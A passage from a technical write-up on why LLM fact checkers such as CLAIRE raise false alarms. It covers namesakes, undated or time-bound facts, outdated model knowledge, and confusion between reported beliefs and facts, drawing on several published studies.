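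| Jonathan Browning was born in 1859, or in 1805 | One is John Browning's half-brother and the other is his father | Not enough information, because the evidence is about someone else |

CLAIRE's tool for telling namesakes apart handles part of this problem and suits the Browning case. But its instructions don't include a check for whether two different names refer to the same thing, which the Bangkok and "DoriMusu 1" cases require. Adding that check would be a small change, though its effect is untested.

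Calling a language model for every pair of names can be slow. Allen and Hatfield cut the time by 45%, with almost no change in accuracy, by using a model only when a simpler program was unsure. The program accepted pairs with a similarity score above 98 out of 100 and rejected those below 45. A fact checker that uses the same lower limit should consult an alias list first, because Bangkok and Krung Thep name the same city but look nothing alike. The upper limit is also risky for people, since the two Khalid Mehmoods would pass it.

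An alias is not good enough when a claim is about the name itself. For example, "The club's nickname is Everton F.C." is false even though the club has that name. The same applies to claims about a person's birth name, the exact title on a document, or what people called a building in a particular year.

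## Time: facts that hold at different dates

Semnani and colleagues found that CLAIRE sometimes flagged facts from different periods as inconsistent because the extracted facts had no dates. The extraction step may well have dropped a date that the original text gave in a heading or an earlier sentence.

CLAIRE's extraction prompt makes it easy to lose a fact's date. It calls for "self-contained" facts that someone could check independently, but doesn't mention dates. It also requires indivisible pieces of information, so a model may split off the year. For WikiCollide, the extractor received only the page title and one block of text between line breaks, so its input left out any date given in the previous paragraph.

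### One claim, with and without its date

Suppose an encyclopedia article on an invented town, Norhaven, has a section headed "2011 census" that begins, "The town had 18,300 residents, a third of whom worked at the shipyard."

| Step | Date lost | Date kept |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Norhaven has 18,300 residents | Norhaven had 18,300 residents in 2011 |
| Search | "Norhaven population" | "Norhaven population 2011" |
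| Evidence | A page giving the population as 16,900 in 2021 | A table with 18,300 for 2011 and 16,900 for 2021 |
| Verdict | Contradiction | Supported |

The first verdict is a false alarm because the town shrank. The extractor also changed "had" to "has", which turned a census result into a claim about today.

Dropping the date from a claim can also hide real errors. If the article had wrongly given 16,900 as the figure for 2011, the undated claim would match the 2021 figure and pass. If the claim kept its date, the checker would compare it with the correct 2011 figure, 18,300, and report the error.

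### Comparing periods

A checker can avoid this kind of false alarm by recording when each statement holds.

1. For the claim and each piece of evidence, note the start and end of the period. If the sentence has no date, look in the surrounding text, the headings and the table captions. Leave the period blank if the date isn't there.
2. Decide whether the fact can change. A chemical formula needs no period. For a one-time event, such as a birth, compare the dates themselves and skip the next step.
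3. If the fact can change, compare the values only where the periods overlap. A period from *a* to *b* overlaps one from *c* to *d* if *a* ≤ *d* and *c* ≤ *b*.
4. If a period is unknown and could affect the verdict, answer "not enough information".

The second step is there because a checker told to accept any difference between dates would also accept wrong dates. For example, the two dates for François de Bourbon-Montpensier's title, 1515 and 1492, are a real contradiction, because he can't have first received it in both years.

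*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) gives the example claim that Alice is the CEO of Company X, judged as of January 2025. The table compares this claim with possible evidence, assuming the company has one CEO at a time.

| Evidence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bob has been CEO since March 2025 | No contradiction | The periods don't overlap |
| Bob was CEO throughout 2024 and 2025 | Contradiction | Bob's period includes all of January 2025 |
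| Bob became CEO in January 2025 | Not enough information | Alice may have been CEO earlier that month |
| Bob is CEO, according to an undated page | Not enough information | Bob's period is unknown |

In the third row, the periods overlap, but both statements can be true because one person may have replaced the other during the month. This happens often with yearly dates, since "Alice was CEO in 2025" usually means that she held the job for at least part of that year. A checker should report a contradiction only if the two statements must apply at the same moment.

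### The date of the event, the source and the check

A checker also has to identify which event a date refers to. Wikipedia's article on redshift said that observations "beginning in 1988" had suggested that the expansion of the universe was accelerating. In Bayer's experiment, ChatGPT reported that the year should be 1998. Bayer thought 1998, when the discovery was published, was the better year to highlight, but rejected the report because the sentence was correct. A cited source confirmed that one of the two research teams had started its project in 1988.

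In a less clear case, an article dated a television award to the "2023 Art Directors Guild Awards", but the ceremony took place in 2024. Wikipedia has long labelled these awards by the year the work came out. Bayer agreed with ChatGPT that 2024 was right, because the guild and the article's source used it, but called the choice "a bit of a judgment call".

A date attached to the wrong event can also be a plain error. The article on the Act of Accord, an English law of 1460, gave 7 October as the day it took effect. ChatGPT flagged that date as only the day Parliament opened, and Bayer corrected the article.

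A report from 2018 may quote a census from 2011, so the checker shouldn't assume that the population figure is for 2018. But apart from plans and forecasts, a source can't describe what happened after it was published. The publication date is also a reasonable estimate for an undated sentence in the present tense, such as "the company employs 300 people".

CAAFC, the checker built by Eldifrawi and colleagues, searches for dated evidence from the time of the claim and from the present. Newer evidence can correct an old mistake, but it can also cause a false alarm. One of their examples is the claim that the US Surgeon General "previously said" that masks don't stop the public catching coronavirus. It was labelled true in the test set, based on evidence from 2020. CAAFC's search found a 2021 article explaining that officials had first discouraged the public from wearing masks and later reversed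 this advice, and three models then labelled the claim false.

Eldifrawi and colleagues treat the old label as outdated. But the claim is about an earlier statement, and a later reversal doesn't change whether someone made it. To refute the claim, the checker would need evidence of what the Surgeon General said at the time.

They found 57 such mismatches among 500 claims in one test set, 73 among 733 in another and 245 among 5,000 in a third. In each case, all three models disagreed with the label after seeing the new evidence. Some of the old evidence was out of date, and some lacked context. Three annotators reviewed 100 of these cases and mostly preferred the new evidence. Even so, the mask example suggests that some of the mismatches may be the checker's errors, so a team should read them before deleting them from its test data.

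The date of the check matters when a claim is about the present. The redshift article also listed a quasar, a very bright galactic core, as the most distant known, but astronomers had found a more distant one in 2021. The article's figures for the most distant galaxies were also out of date. Bayer accepted these as real errors because the article presented old records as current. If the records had been labelled "as of 2018", the later discoveries wouldn't have contradicted them.

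A team needs a default date for checking claims that don't have one. The date of the check makes sense for an encyclopedia, because readers expect the present tense to describe today. For a speech or an old newspaper article, the date of publication is better. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* fixes a reference time for its labels, so that a claim's correct label doesn't depend on when someone runs the test. Older test sets often have no reference time. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) looks for questions in these sets whose answers have changed and retrieves the current answers from the web. Without such a correction, a checker with up-to-date evidence can lose marks for correct answers.

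### Rewriting facts so that they stand alone

Without the surrounding paragraph, a reader can't tell from "She won it again the following year" who won, what she won or in which year. Decontextualization means rewriting a sentence so that it keeps its meaning on its own, for example as "Marie Example won the Norhaven regatta in 2012".

Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, propose two criteria for deciding how much to add. The new sentence should identify the people, things and events it is about without the original text, and it should add as little as possible. Among suitable versions, they prefer the one that the most documents could support. For example, "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" is better than a version that also includes her birthday and her club, because few articles about her will mention both.

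They call a fact that meets both criteria a molecular fact and produce it in two steps. GPT-4 Turbo first identifies the claim's main subject and uses what it learned in training to determine whether other people or things share the name. If so, it picks a type of detail that would tell them apart, such as a profession or birth year. In the second step, it uses the original text to add that detail to the claim.

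Gunjal and Durrett tested this on 726 facts from generated biographies of people who share a name with someone else. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and rested on evidence about the right person. They compared molecular facts with the original atomic facts and with facts rewritten using either a simple prompt or a more restrictive one called SAFE.

| Version | Correct verdicts | True facts wrongly rejected, as a share of all facts | Average length |
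|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | 68.7% | 1.8% | 7.6 words |
| Simple rewrite | 76.2% | 3.9% | 15.6 words |
| SAFE rewrite | 73.4% | 2.8% | 9.9 words |
| Molecular | 74.7% | 4.8% | 15.0 words |

All three kinds of rewriting improved accuracy, mainly because fewer facts matched articles about the wrong person. But they also led the checker to reject more true facts, which is the error that matters most here. This happened most often with molecular facts. However, when the researchers read 25 examples for each method, they found that 52% of the molecular facts were both clear and free of unnecessary detail, compared with 24% for SAFE and 16% for the simple prompt.

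A second experiment shows how extra detail causes rejections. A rewriting prompt turned "The album was released in 2018" into a sentence about the "Blackpink in Your Area" compilation album. Evidence that confirms the year but doesn't call the album a compilation doesn't fully support the rewritten sentence. The researchers generated evidence that left out one such detail and ran the checker again. With the simple prompt, 13.4% of all facts changed from supported to unsupported, compared with 3.9% with SAFE. After reading these cases, the researchers judged the added detail unnecessary for 9.6% of all facts with the simple prompt and 1.7% with SAFE.

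The study tested ambiguous names, not missing dates, but dates involve the same trade-off. If the claim becomes "In 2011, a third of Norhaven's residents worked at the shipyard", a passage that states the same fact without the year doesn't fully support it. A checker with only two labels may then report an error.

Storing the date separately from the fact avoids some of these false alarms, because the checker can compare the fact and the period in turn. *PASS-FC* (2025) uses a "Time" field for the period in which a claim holds, which the model must fill in using only the claim and its context. In TriQua, Liu and colleagues attach details such as dates to a basic fact made up of a subject, a relation and an object.

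Some extraction prompts define time too narrowly to cover the Norhaven census. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has the model mark temporal relationships before it splits a sentence, but defines them as sequence or overlap, as in "X happened after Y". The prompt also requires each fact to keep its meaning out of context, which should preserve dates, but a model could easily overlook a date that isn't part of such a relationship.

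Checking facts after extraction can also fail to catch missing dates. Liu and colleagues have a model look for "pointers", words that make no sense without the source, such as "other conferences". If the source explains a pointer, the fact fails the check. But "Norhaven has 18,300 residents" contains no such word, so it could pass without its date. A better check for missing dates would test whether the fact could change over time and, if so, whether it has a date.

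Some missing dates are harmless. Metropolitansky and Larson argue that missing context is a problem only if adding it would change the verdict from true to false or the reverse. A team could test this by adding dates by hand to a sample of undated claims and running the checker again. The share of verdicts that change would show whether the extraction step is worth improving.

#### CLAIRE's rewriting step

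CLAIRE tries to restore lost context after the search, just before it gives a verdict. The model then has the evidence, the article's title and the passage that contained the claim. The prompt instructs it to rewrite the claim with context from the article, and to correct the claim if the extraction step distorted it.

This could work for Norhaven if the title included the section heading, as titles do in CLAIRE's evidence. The model could then restore the year from "2011 census" in the heading. But it can't recover a date from an earlier paragraph that isn't in its input.

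The prompt also has no instruction to rewrite the evidence, which may be just as incomplete. It refers the model to the worked examples on "time-related issues", but none of the five is about time. Semnani and colleagues didn't test the rewriting step separately, so its effect is unknown. An obvious improvement would be to add an example about time, such as two population figures from different years with an inconsistency score of 0.

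### Changes and conflicts between Wikipedia and Wikidata

In *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs*, Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy (2026) counted how often two sources differ because of time or level of detail. Their system, Kontrast, compares answers from Wikipedia's tables and related text with answers from Wikidata. They took 2,870 questions with Wikipedia-based answers from existing test sets and used a language model to turn each into a database query for a May 2025 copy of Wikidata. Simple rules sorted the clearest pairs of answers, and another model classified the rest.

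When Qwen3-235B, the largest of three models tested, wrote the queries, about 1,340 questions had a usable answer from both sources. The numbers below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Result | Share | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 38.6% | 517 | "George II" and "George II of Great Britain" |
| Wikidata more detailed or complete | 11.3% | 151 | *Chariots of Fire* came out in 1981, or on 30 March 1981 and five later dates |
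| Wikipedia more detailed or complete | 9.4% | 126 | A list of a film's main actors, or just Johnny Depp |
| Temporal change | 2.0% | 27 | Two dates for the last episode of *Designated Survivor* |
| Different answer | 38.7% | 519 | Dakar is 22 m or 10 m above sea level |

The television series seemed to have ended with its second season on 16 May 2018, the date still given in the Wikipedia-based answer. A third season then ended on 7 June 2019. Both answers were right at the time, but only the 2019 date is right today.

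In the *Chariots of Fire* example, the first release date falls within 1981, so the two do not conflict. Two of the later dates are in 1982, but they are for releases in other countries. A checker that treats every date as a period can match the first release date to 1981, but it also needs to know the country to accept the other dates.

Many of the 519 different answers came from faulty queries rather than real contradictions, for example when the model chose the wrong person or property. Others arose because Wikidata lacked the detail needed. Even the two elevations for Dakar may be for different places in the city.

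The count of temporal changes is probably too low. The classifying model was given only the question and the two answers, not the dates of the sources, so two undated population figures from different censuses would look like an ordinary disagreement. Wei and colleagues describe temporal changes as frequent for populations, rankings and schedules. An annotator checked 80 of the labels and found no mistakes, but only ten were temporal changes and ten were different answers, too few to show how many changes over time the system misclassified.

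### When the model's own knowledge is out of date

Even with the right claim, evidence and dates, a checker can raise a false alarm because the model relies on what it learned in training. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, using 3,995 true claims about events from 2024 and 2025, all of which happened after the models' training data ended. They kept only claims that the models had rejected without evidence, then supplied correct evidence from the sources cited on Wikipedia.

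In a separate test, the models received false evidence about older claims. The last column, calculated from the published results, shows how often a model that had been right without evidence kept its verdict.

| Model | True recent claims still rejected with correct evidence | Correct verdicts kept despite false evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3% | 31% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 70% |
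| GPT-4o mini | 44% | 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 64% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% | 55% |
| Phi-4 | 75% | 49% |

Every rejection in the middle column is a false alarm. Llama 3 8B looks best there, but mostly because it tends to accept whatever evidence it is given. False evidence changed more than two thirds of its correct verdicts. A team that chose a model only because it accepts new information might get one that also accepts misinformation.

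These percentages overstate how often the models would reject recent claims in general, because the test left out claims they had accepted from the start. The test also doesn't show that outdated knowledge caused every rejection. A model may lack information about a new event and treat unfamiliar claims as false by default. The main test allowed only "support" and "refute", so there was no neutral answer for uncertain cases.

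Sun and colleagues also tried a remedy that runs each model five times with the evidence and five times without it, then uses the difference in stability to decide which verdict to trust. The method was the best or close to the best for five of six models, but it doesn't solve the problem. Even when the evidence was correct, the models were right only 63% to 69% of the time.

#### Lasting facts and events

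*Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (Yao, Sun and Xue, 2025) compared lasting facts, such as a tennis player's nationality, with events, such as a match on a particular day. GPT-4o judged 697 claims, many of them false, from news stories it had written. The prompt gave the current date but no evidence.

In a single run with randomness turned down, GPT-4o gave wrong verdicts on 1.6% of the lasting facts and 5.9% of the events. It gave no verdict on almost half of each. With a majority vote over five runs with more randomness, it was right about 80% of the lasting facts but only 36% of the events. The gap between the two therefore depends heavily on how the model is run. The errors include false claims that the model accepted, so they aren't all false alarms.

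Search results helped GPT-4o judge false claims but made it worse at judging true ones. It rejected 24 of the 165 true claims with search results, up from 4 without them, and the number it judged correctly fell from 143 to 111. Across true and false claims, irrelevant search results caused 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts.

A claim can lose its time limit when a model searches for evidence. A story described shark attacks off Maine between 30 June and 4 July 2024, and one claim said that "the first shark attack" had taken place on 30 June. GPT-4o called this false because a shark had killed a woman in Maine before then. But the claim meant the first attack in that series, so the earlier death didn't refute it, whether or not the story was true. Words such as "first", "latest" and "record" need a period, as population figures do.

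#### Finding outdated knowledge

*RealFactBench* (2025) also found that models were much worse at checking claims from after their training data ended. A model's stated confidence may not help, because it can be high for something that used to be true. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) used 1,342 Wikidata facts with dated histories to test whether a model's internal activity reveals that a fact has changed since training. A score based on this activity separated changed facts from unchanged ones with an AUROC of 0.99. A similar score for uncertainty reached only 0.54, barely better than guessing.

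A checker could use such a score to send doubtful cases to a person, but nobody has shown that this reduces false alarms. Computing the score requires access to the model's internal workings, which companies that sell models through an online service usually don't provide.

The developer's stated training cutoff isn't a reliable guide to where a model's knowledge ends. According to *LLMLagBench* (2025), even a single cutoff date can be hard to interpret, because a model may learn different things at different stages of training. Models' own statements about their cutoffs can also be wrong. A more practical test is to collect true, well-documented claims about events from each of the past 24 months and give them to the checker with correct evidence. If rejections rise sharply from a certain month on, claims about events from that month or later need extra review.

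## Beliefs, reports and viewpoints

"Alice believes Earth is flat" and "Bob believes Earth is round" can both be true, because each sentence describes one person's opinion. Semnani and colleagues use this pair to illustrate false alarms in which CLAIRE failed to distinguish one viewpoint from another, a belief from the truth, or an intention from an action.

A checker that ignores the words "Alice believes" and "Bob believes" compares "Earth is flat" with "Earth is round" and wrongly reports that the original statements contradict each other. A missing date can cause the same error, but a missing attribution also changes what evidence the checker needs. Photographs from space can refute the claim that Earth is flat, but refuting the claim that Alice believes it requires evidence about her.

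### What different verbs imply

A sentence that reports a belief has a holder, such as Alice, and a content p, such as "Earth is flat". "Alice believes p" does not imply p, but "Alice knows p" does. Linguists call verbs such as "know" and "realise" factive, because a writer who uses them presents the content as true. Verbs such as "believe", "claim" and "hope" are non-factive and leave open whether the content is true. *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2023) illustrates the difference with two sentences. "She realized that a balloon hit a light post" implies that something hit the post, but "I suspect a balloon hit a light post" doesn't.

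Factive verbs normally keep this implication in negative sentences. "Alice doesn't know that the bridge is closed" still implies that the bridge is closed, but "Alice doesn't believe that the bridge is closed" leaves open whether it is.

| One statement | Another statement | Can both be true? |
|---|---|---|
| Alice believes Earth is flat | Bob believes Earth is round | Yes |
| Alice believes Earth is flat | Earth is round | Yes |
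| Alice knows that Earth is flat | Earth is round | No |
| Alice doesn't know that Earth is round | Earth is flat | No |
| Alice believes Earth is flat | Alice doesn't believe Earth is flat | Not at the same time |

"Alice believes Earth is flat" and "Alice believes Earth is round" are a borderline case. They are compatible under the strict definition, because people can hold inconsistent beliefs, but they contradict each other under the looser one, because hardly anyone would believe both at once.

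A factive verb such as "know" shows only that the writer accepts the claim that follows it. A newspaper report that the mayor "knows" a bridge is unsafe presents the danger as a fact, but the report may be wrong.

*SETI* (2023), a test of models' reasoning, lists 15 verbs that imply that the statement after them is true, including "know", "realize", "admit" and "discover", and 15 that don't, including "believe", "claim", "hope" and "argue". Such a list is a useful starting point, but context can override it. *SETI* puts "find" in the same group as "know", yet "The jury found that the driver was negligent" reports a verdict that an appeal court could overturn. People also use "know" loosely, as in "I knew we would lose, but we won".

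Linguists disagree about how much these exceptions matter. *Polish Natural Language Inference and Factivity* (2022) rejects an earlier argument that no clear line separates factive from non-factive verbs. Without settling this dispute, a checker can have the model judge each sentence in context and use the list to pick out verdicts that need rechecking.

A non-factive verb such as "thinks" can also suggest that a belief is false, without implying it. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, which covers 41 open models, reports that people and models are more inclined to attribute a false belief to John after "John thinks" than after a description of where he looks. "The mayor thinks the bridge is safe" may therefore hint that it isn't. A checker shouldn't count this hint as evidence that the bridge is unsafe.

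### Three questions that a checker can confuse

Murzaku and Rambow (2025), in *Zero-Shot Belief*, discuss the sentence "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers". It raises three separate questions:

- **Did the company say this?** Yes, according to the sentence.
- **Is it true that the company is phasing out the routers?** The sentence leaves this open.
- **Does the writer assert that the company is phasing them out?** No, the writer only reports the company's statement.

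Suppose a checker finds that Trurit was still installing these routers a year later. The company's statement may then have been false, but the sentence reporting it is still true if the company made the statement. To refute the sentence, the checker would need evidence that the company didn't make the statement, such as a full transcript that doesn't mention the routers. CAAFC failed to distinguish whether a remark was true from whether it was made when it rejected the claim about the Surgeon General's earlier remark on masks.

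Murzaku and Rambow tested how well seven models tracked who presents what as true. They used FactBank, a collection of texts in which annotators recorded the commitments of the writer and of the people or organisations mentioned. The best F1 was 78.9% for the writer's commitments and 25.3% for those of other sources.

The score is low partly because an answer had to match the annotators' source, event and label exactly. Of the best model's 326 classified errors, 150 concerned which words counted as events, which matters little for fact checking. But in 123 cases the model got the source wrong, often by naming the writer instead of the person quoted. A checker that did this would treat a reported opinion as the writer's own assertion.

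### Intentions and actions

In the remaining 53 errors, the model chose the wrong label, often by treating an event as true or probable when the text left it open. For example, "Mary offered to buy an apple" doesn't show whether she bought one. "In March, the council planned to close the bridge in May" is compatible with "The bridge stayed open all year", because the council may have changed its mind, but it conflicts with "In March, the council had no plans to close the bridge".

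Some verbs indicate whether an action took place. "The council managed to close the bridge" implies that the bridge closed, and "The council failed to close the bridge" implies that it didn't. "Intended", "promised", "agreed" and "offered" don't indicate whether the action took place. A checker should therefore compare claims about plans separately from claims about outcomes.

Reporting a possibility as an outcome can also be a real error. Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024) describe an example in *TOFUEVAL*, a test set of summaries of interviews and council meetings. In one summary, a judge "has allowed" thousands of students to potentially graduate even though they didn't pass. According to the source, the ruling could allow this but had not yet done so. The checker should flag the summary because it overstates the source.

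### Differences of perspective and scholarly disputes

CLAIRE's prompt has one worked example about perspectives. The claim is "Stress is harmful to health, as mentioned in the medical literature", and the document describes stress as necessary for growth and development. The inconsistency score is 0 because, according to the prompt, the claim is about chronic stress, while the document is about acute stress or "eustress", a beneficial kind.

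The score is reasonable, but the example is a poor guide to differences of opinion. The statements are compatible because they concern different kinds of stress, not because their authors have different opinions. If the document had stated that chronic stress never harms health, it would have contradicted the claim that stress is harmful, even if its author called this a perspective. A model might learn from the example to excuse any disagreement. None of the prompt's examples has two people with opposing beliefs, so adding the Alice and Bob case would be an obvious improvement, though this hasn't been tested.

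Scholarly disputes are harder to judge because they could count as either false alarms or real contradictions. Semnani and colleagues include "legitimate variation in scholarly interpretation" among the differences that CLAIRE should accept, since the consensus about a historical event or a scientific classification can change. But some confirmed contradictions in WikiCollide are differences in how articles define or interpret a term.

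A team can decide more consistently by checking whether each text attributes the interpretation to someone. Suppose an article about a castle in the invented town of Norhaven contains the sentence "The castle dates from 1180".

| Another text | Verdict | What an editor might need to know |
|---|---|---|
| "The castle dates from 1250" | Contradiction | At least one of the dates is wrong |
| "The historian Ann Berg dates the castle to 1250" | No contradiction | The article may present a disputed date as settled |
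| "Historians disagree about when the castle dates from" | No contradiction | The article may present a disputed date as settled |

In the last two cases, a checker could report the date as "disputed" instead of wrong. But if the article contained "All historians date the castle to 1180", Berg's view would refute that claim, because a claim about a consensus is about what people think.

An article can also report a mistaken claim accurately by attributing it to its source. Semnani and colleagues give the example of a claim that the Ottoman Empire first developed the use of explosive shells in naval warfare in 1640. They call it inconsistent because historical records document earlier use by other naval powers. If the article had attributed the claim to a particular historian, those records would be evidence against the historian's view, but the article could still have reported that view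 correctly.

### How well models recognise beliefs

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested 15 models on KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation), a set of 13,000 questions across 13 tasks. Some questions ask whether a statement is true. Others state that the speaker or another person, such as Mary, holds a belief and then ask whether that person holds it, as in "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The right answer to these questions is always yes, even if p is false.

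*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, the 2025 version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, covers 24 models. The table shows average accuracy, and its first two rows come from Nature Asia's press release of the same title (2025). "Newer" means GPT-4o (May 2024) and later models, so these results are no longer current.

| Task | Newer models | Older models |
|---|---|---|
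| Judging true statements | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| Judging false statements | 91.5% | 71.5% |
| Confirming a false belief in the first person | 62.6% | 52.5% |
| Confirming a false belief in the third person | 95% | 79% |

Models confirmed first-person beliefs much more reliably when the beliefs were true. GPT-4o confirmed 98.2% of true beliefs and 64.4% of false ones. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, confirmed over 90% of true beliefs and 14.4% of false ones.

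The models often corrected a false belief instead of confirming that the speaker held it. In Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), James Zou, one of the researchers, describes telling ChatGPT that he believes people use only 10% of their brains. If he then asks what fraction he believes people use, the model correctly explains that the 10% figure is a myth, but doesn't say what he believes.

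KaBLE's most striking failures concern a user's own beliefs, which a fact checker rarely has to judge. The third-person result matters more for fact checking, because encyclopedias and news reports mostly describe other people's beliefs. There, the newer models were only 1.6% less accurate on false beliefs than on true ones, compared with 15.5% for the older models. This suggests that newer models can usually recognise that someone else holds a false belief when a single sentence states it clearly.

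Suzgun and colleagues also found that models did not reliably treat knowledge as requiring truth. A model with this weakness could treat a third-person report such as "Mary knows that the bridge is closed" as a mere opinion and miss the contradiction with "The bridge is open".

#### How wording and instructions change the result

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) repeated KaBLE's first-person confirmation task with 18 expressions of belief. They tested ten open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families on 1,000 statements, half of them true, with each expression.

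The gap between accuracy on true and false statements depended heavily on the wording. It was 28 percentage points for "I believe", 49 for "I am certain" and 50 for "I vaguely remember". For "I seriously doubt", it was −14, so models did better when the statement was false. This reversal makes sense if the models were judging the statement instead of the user's attitude. Doubting a false statement is reasonable, so a model that checks the facts will tend to answer "yes" when the user doubts something false and "no" when the user doubts something true.

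Nguyen and Salim then added one of three instructions to the prompt. One required fact-checking, one allowed it, and one reminded the model that "your job is not fact checking". The table shows accuracy on false statements, averaged over the ten models.

| Expression | No added instruction | Required | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe, think, suppose, am certain (average) | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
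| Vaguely remember | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
| Am 80% confident | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| Seriously doubt | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

Forbidding fact-checking also improved accuracy on true statements for all four groups of expressions, so there was no trade-off in this test. The models could evidently recognise the belief, but by default they often fact-checked it instead.

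Models varied widely in how much they needed an instruction not to fact-check. With "I believe" and no such instruction, Gemma 3 27B answered correctly for 97% of the false beliefs, while Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B did so for only 33%. With the instruction, they reached 100% and 96%.

The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. In a sample of 9,000 answers, another model classified the reasoning in 42.9% as mainly checking the facts. For false statements, those answers were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. This comparison can't show that fact-checking caused the errors, since some prompts may encourage both. The experiment with instructions is stronger evidence because only the instruction changed.

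Nguyen and Salim also tried reducing the models' attention to the disputed statement while they wrote their answers. Attention weights determine how strongly each earlier word influences the next one. With this change, Llama 3.1 8B confirmed 71% of false beliefs instead of 59%. When it was asked whether the same kind of statement was true, its accuracy on false statements fell only from 83% to 80%. But for eight of the other nine models, average accuracy at confirming beliefs changed by about one point or less, and Llama 3.2 3B got worse. The method also requires access to a model's internal workings, so a clearer instruction is a better remedy for most teams.

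#### From confirming a belief to comparing two texts

A fact checker has to compare a claim with separate passages, which may describe a belief in other words or attribute it to several people. KaBLE questions don't test this, because they state a belief and then repeat it almost word for word. Some KaBLE tasks add a second person who doesn't hold the belief, which is closer to the case of Alice and Bob, but they still include no separate evidence to compare.

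The errors also have different triggers. In KaBLE, models mostly make errors when a belief is false. A checker can raise a false alarm about Alice and Bob because their beliefs differ, even if nobody knows who is right. Neither study measures how often checkers raise such alarms, so their accuracy figures are not false-alarm rates.

Nguyen and Salim's results suggest a risk for checkers, because a fact-checking prompt resembles the instruction that made models worse at confirming beliefs. A checker can't work under a general ban on checking facts, but a team could split the task between two prompts. One would ask only whether the evidence shows that the person holds the view, with a reminder not to judge whether the view is correct. The other would compare the facts that each source asserts. Nobody has tested this arrangement on the false alarms described here.

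### Opinions restated as facts

A checker should not accept every difference in attribution. If a source reads "Alice believes Earth is flat" and its summary reads "Earth is flat", the summary presents her opinion as fact. Tang and colleagues call this error "Stating Opinion As Fact". In one of their examples, a summary states that airlines have forfeited the right to regulate themselves, but in the source this is the opinion of a man named Trippler.

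The source leaves open whether Trippler is right, so the summary doesn't contradict it. A checker that looks only for contradictions will miss the error. A checker with the labels "supported" and "not supported" could catch it, but an editor who sees "not supported" might think the source never mentions the idea. A separate label, such as "missing attribution", would show what needs fixing.

An attribution can also be too broad. In another summary, some airlines argue that weather and labour problems are beyond their control, "but experts disagree". The experts in the source don't disagree about the weather. The checker has to compare each side's exact opinion, not just confirm that the experts and airlines disagree about something.

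Tang and colleagues didn't find LLMs especially good at catching such errors. GPT-4 usually had the best balance between catching errors and accepting correct summaries, but smaller programs designed for checking summaries caught a larger share of every type of error than the LLMs tested. The models were from 2023, so the ranking may have changed.

Basmov and colleagues found a similar weakness in a June 2023 version of GPT-4. They gave it sentences in which someone only hopes or believes something, for example that a Danish princess has had a healthy baby boy, and asked whether a statement such as "Someone has given birth to a healthy baby boy" was true, false or neutral. The right answer was always "neutral", but GPT-4 answered "true" for 97% of the pairs in this set and 44% in another. In a third set, which used words such as "allegedly" or "reportedly", it answered "true" for 61%. People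 almost always chose "neutral" in all three sets.

Asking ChatGPT to reason step by step produced more "neutral" answers, including after factive verbs such as "realise", where "neutral" was often wrong. It did not make the model better at distinguishing factive from non-factive verbs.

A checker that ignores the verb may therefore wrongly accept an opinion as proof when it agrees with the claim, or wrongly report a contradiction when it disagrees. An instruction to "ignore differences of opinion" addresses only the false alarms and might lead the model to overlook missing attributions. A better instruction, also untested, would cover both cases: "A person's opinion neither proves nor refutes its content."

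### Separating the person from the view

CLAIRE's extraction prompt doesn't mention attributions, so CLAIRE can drop the attribution from a claim before comparing it with the evidence. The evidence passages usually keep their attributions because CLAIRE doesn't split them into facts. The following procedure keeps the attributions in both the claims and the evidence.

1. During extraction, record who holds the view, the verb, the content and the date. "Mayor Lund said on 3 May that the bridge was safe" must not become "The bridge is safe".
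2. Decide what each source asserts. With a non-factive verb, the source asserts only that the person holds or expressed the view. With a factive verb, it normally also asserts the content.
3. Compare holder with holder. If both texts report the same person's view on the same subject at the same time, incompatible contents are a contradiction. If the views belong to different people, they aren't.
4. Compare content with content only if both sources assert it.
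5. If the holder is unclear and could affect the verdict, answer "not enough information".

Some sentences contain several layers of attribution, such as "According to the *Norhaven Gazette*, Lund said that Moe thinks the bridge is unsafe." The checker should keep all three names, because the newspaper may have misquoted Lund, Lund may have misunderstood Moe, or Moe may be wrong about the bridge.

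The next table applies the procedure to three claims about the bridge, with evidence that agrees or disagrees. All the statements refer to the same day. "Compatible" means that both statements can be true but the evidence doesn't establish the claim. A checker with the three standard labels would use "not enough information" for these cases.

| Evidence | Claim: the bridge is safe | Claim: Lund believes the bridge is safe | Claim: Lund knows that the bridge is safe |
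|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge is safe | Supported | Compatible | Compatible |
| Lund believes it is safe | Compatible | Supported | Compatible |
| Moe believes it is safe | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible |
| The bridge is unsafe | Contradiction | Compatible | Contradiction |
| Lund believes it is unsafe | Compatible | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| Moe believes it is unsafe | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible |

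The claim about Lund's knowledge has two contradictions because a person can know something only if it is true and they believe it. The verdicts about Lund's beliefs use the looser definition of contradiction, since a confused mayor could hold both views.

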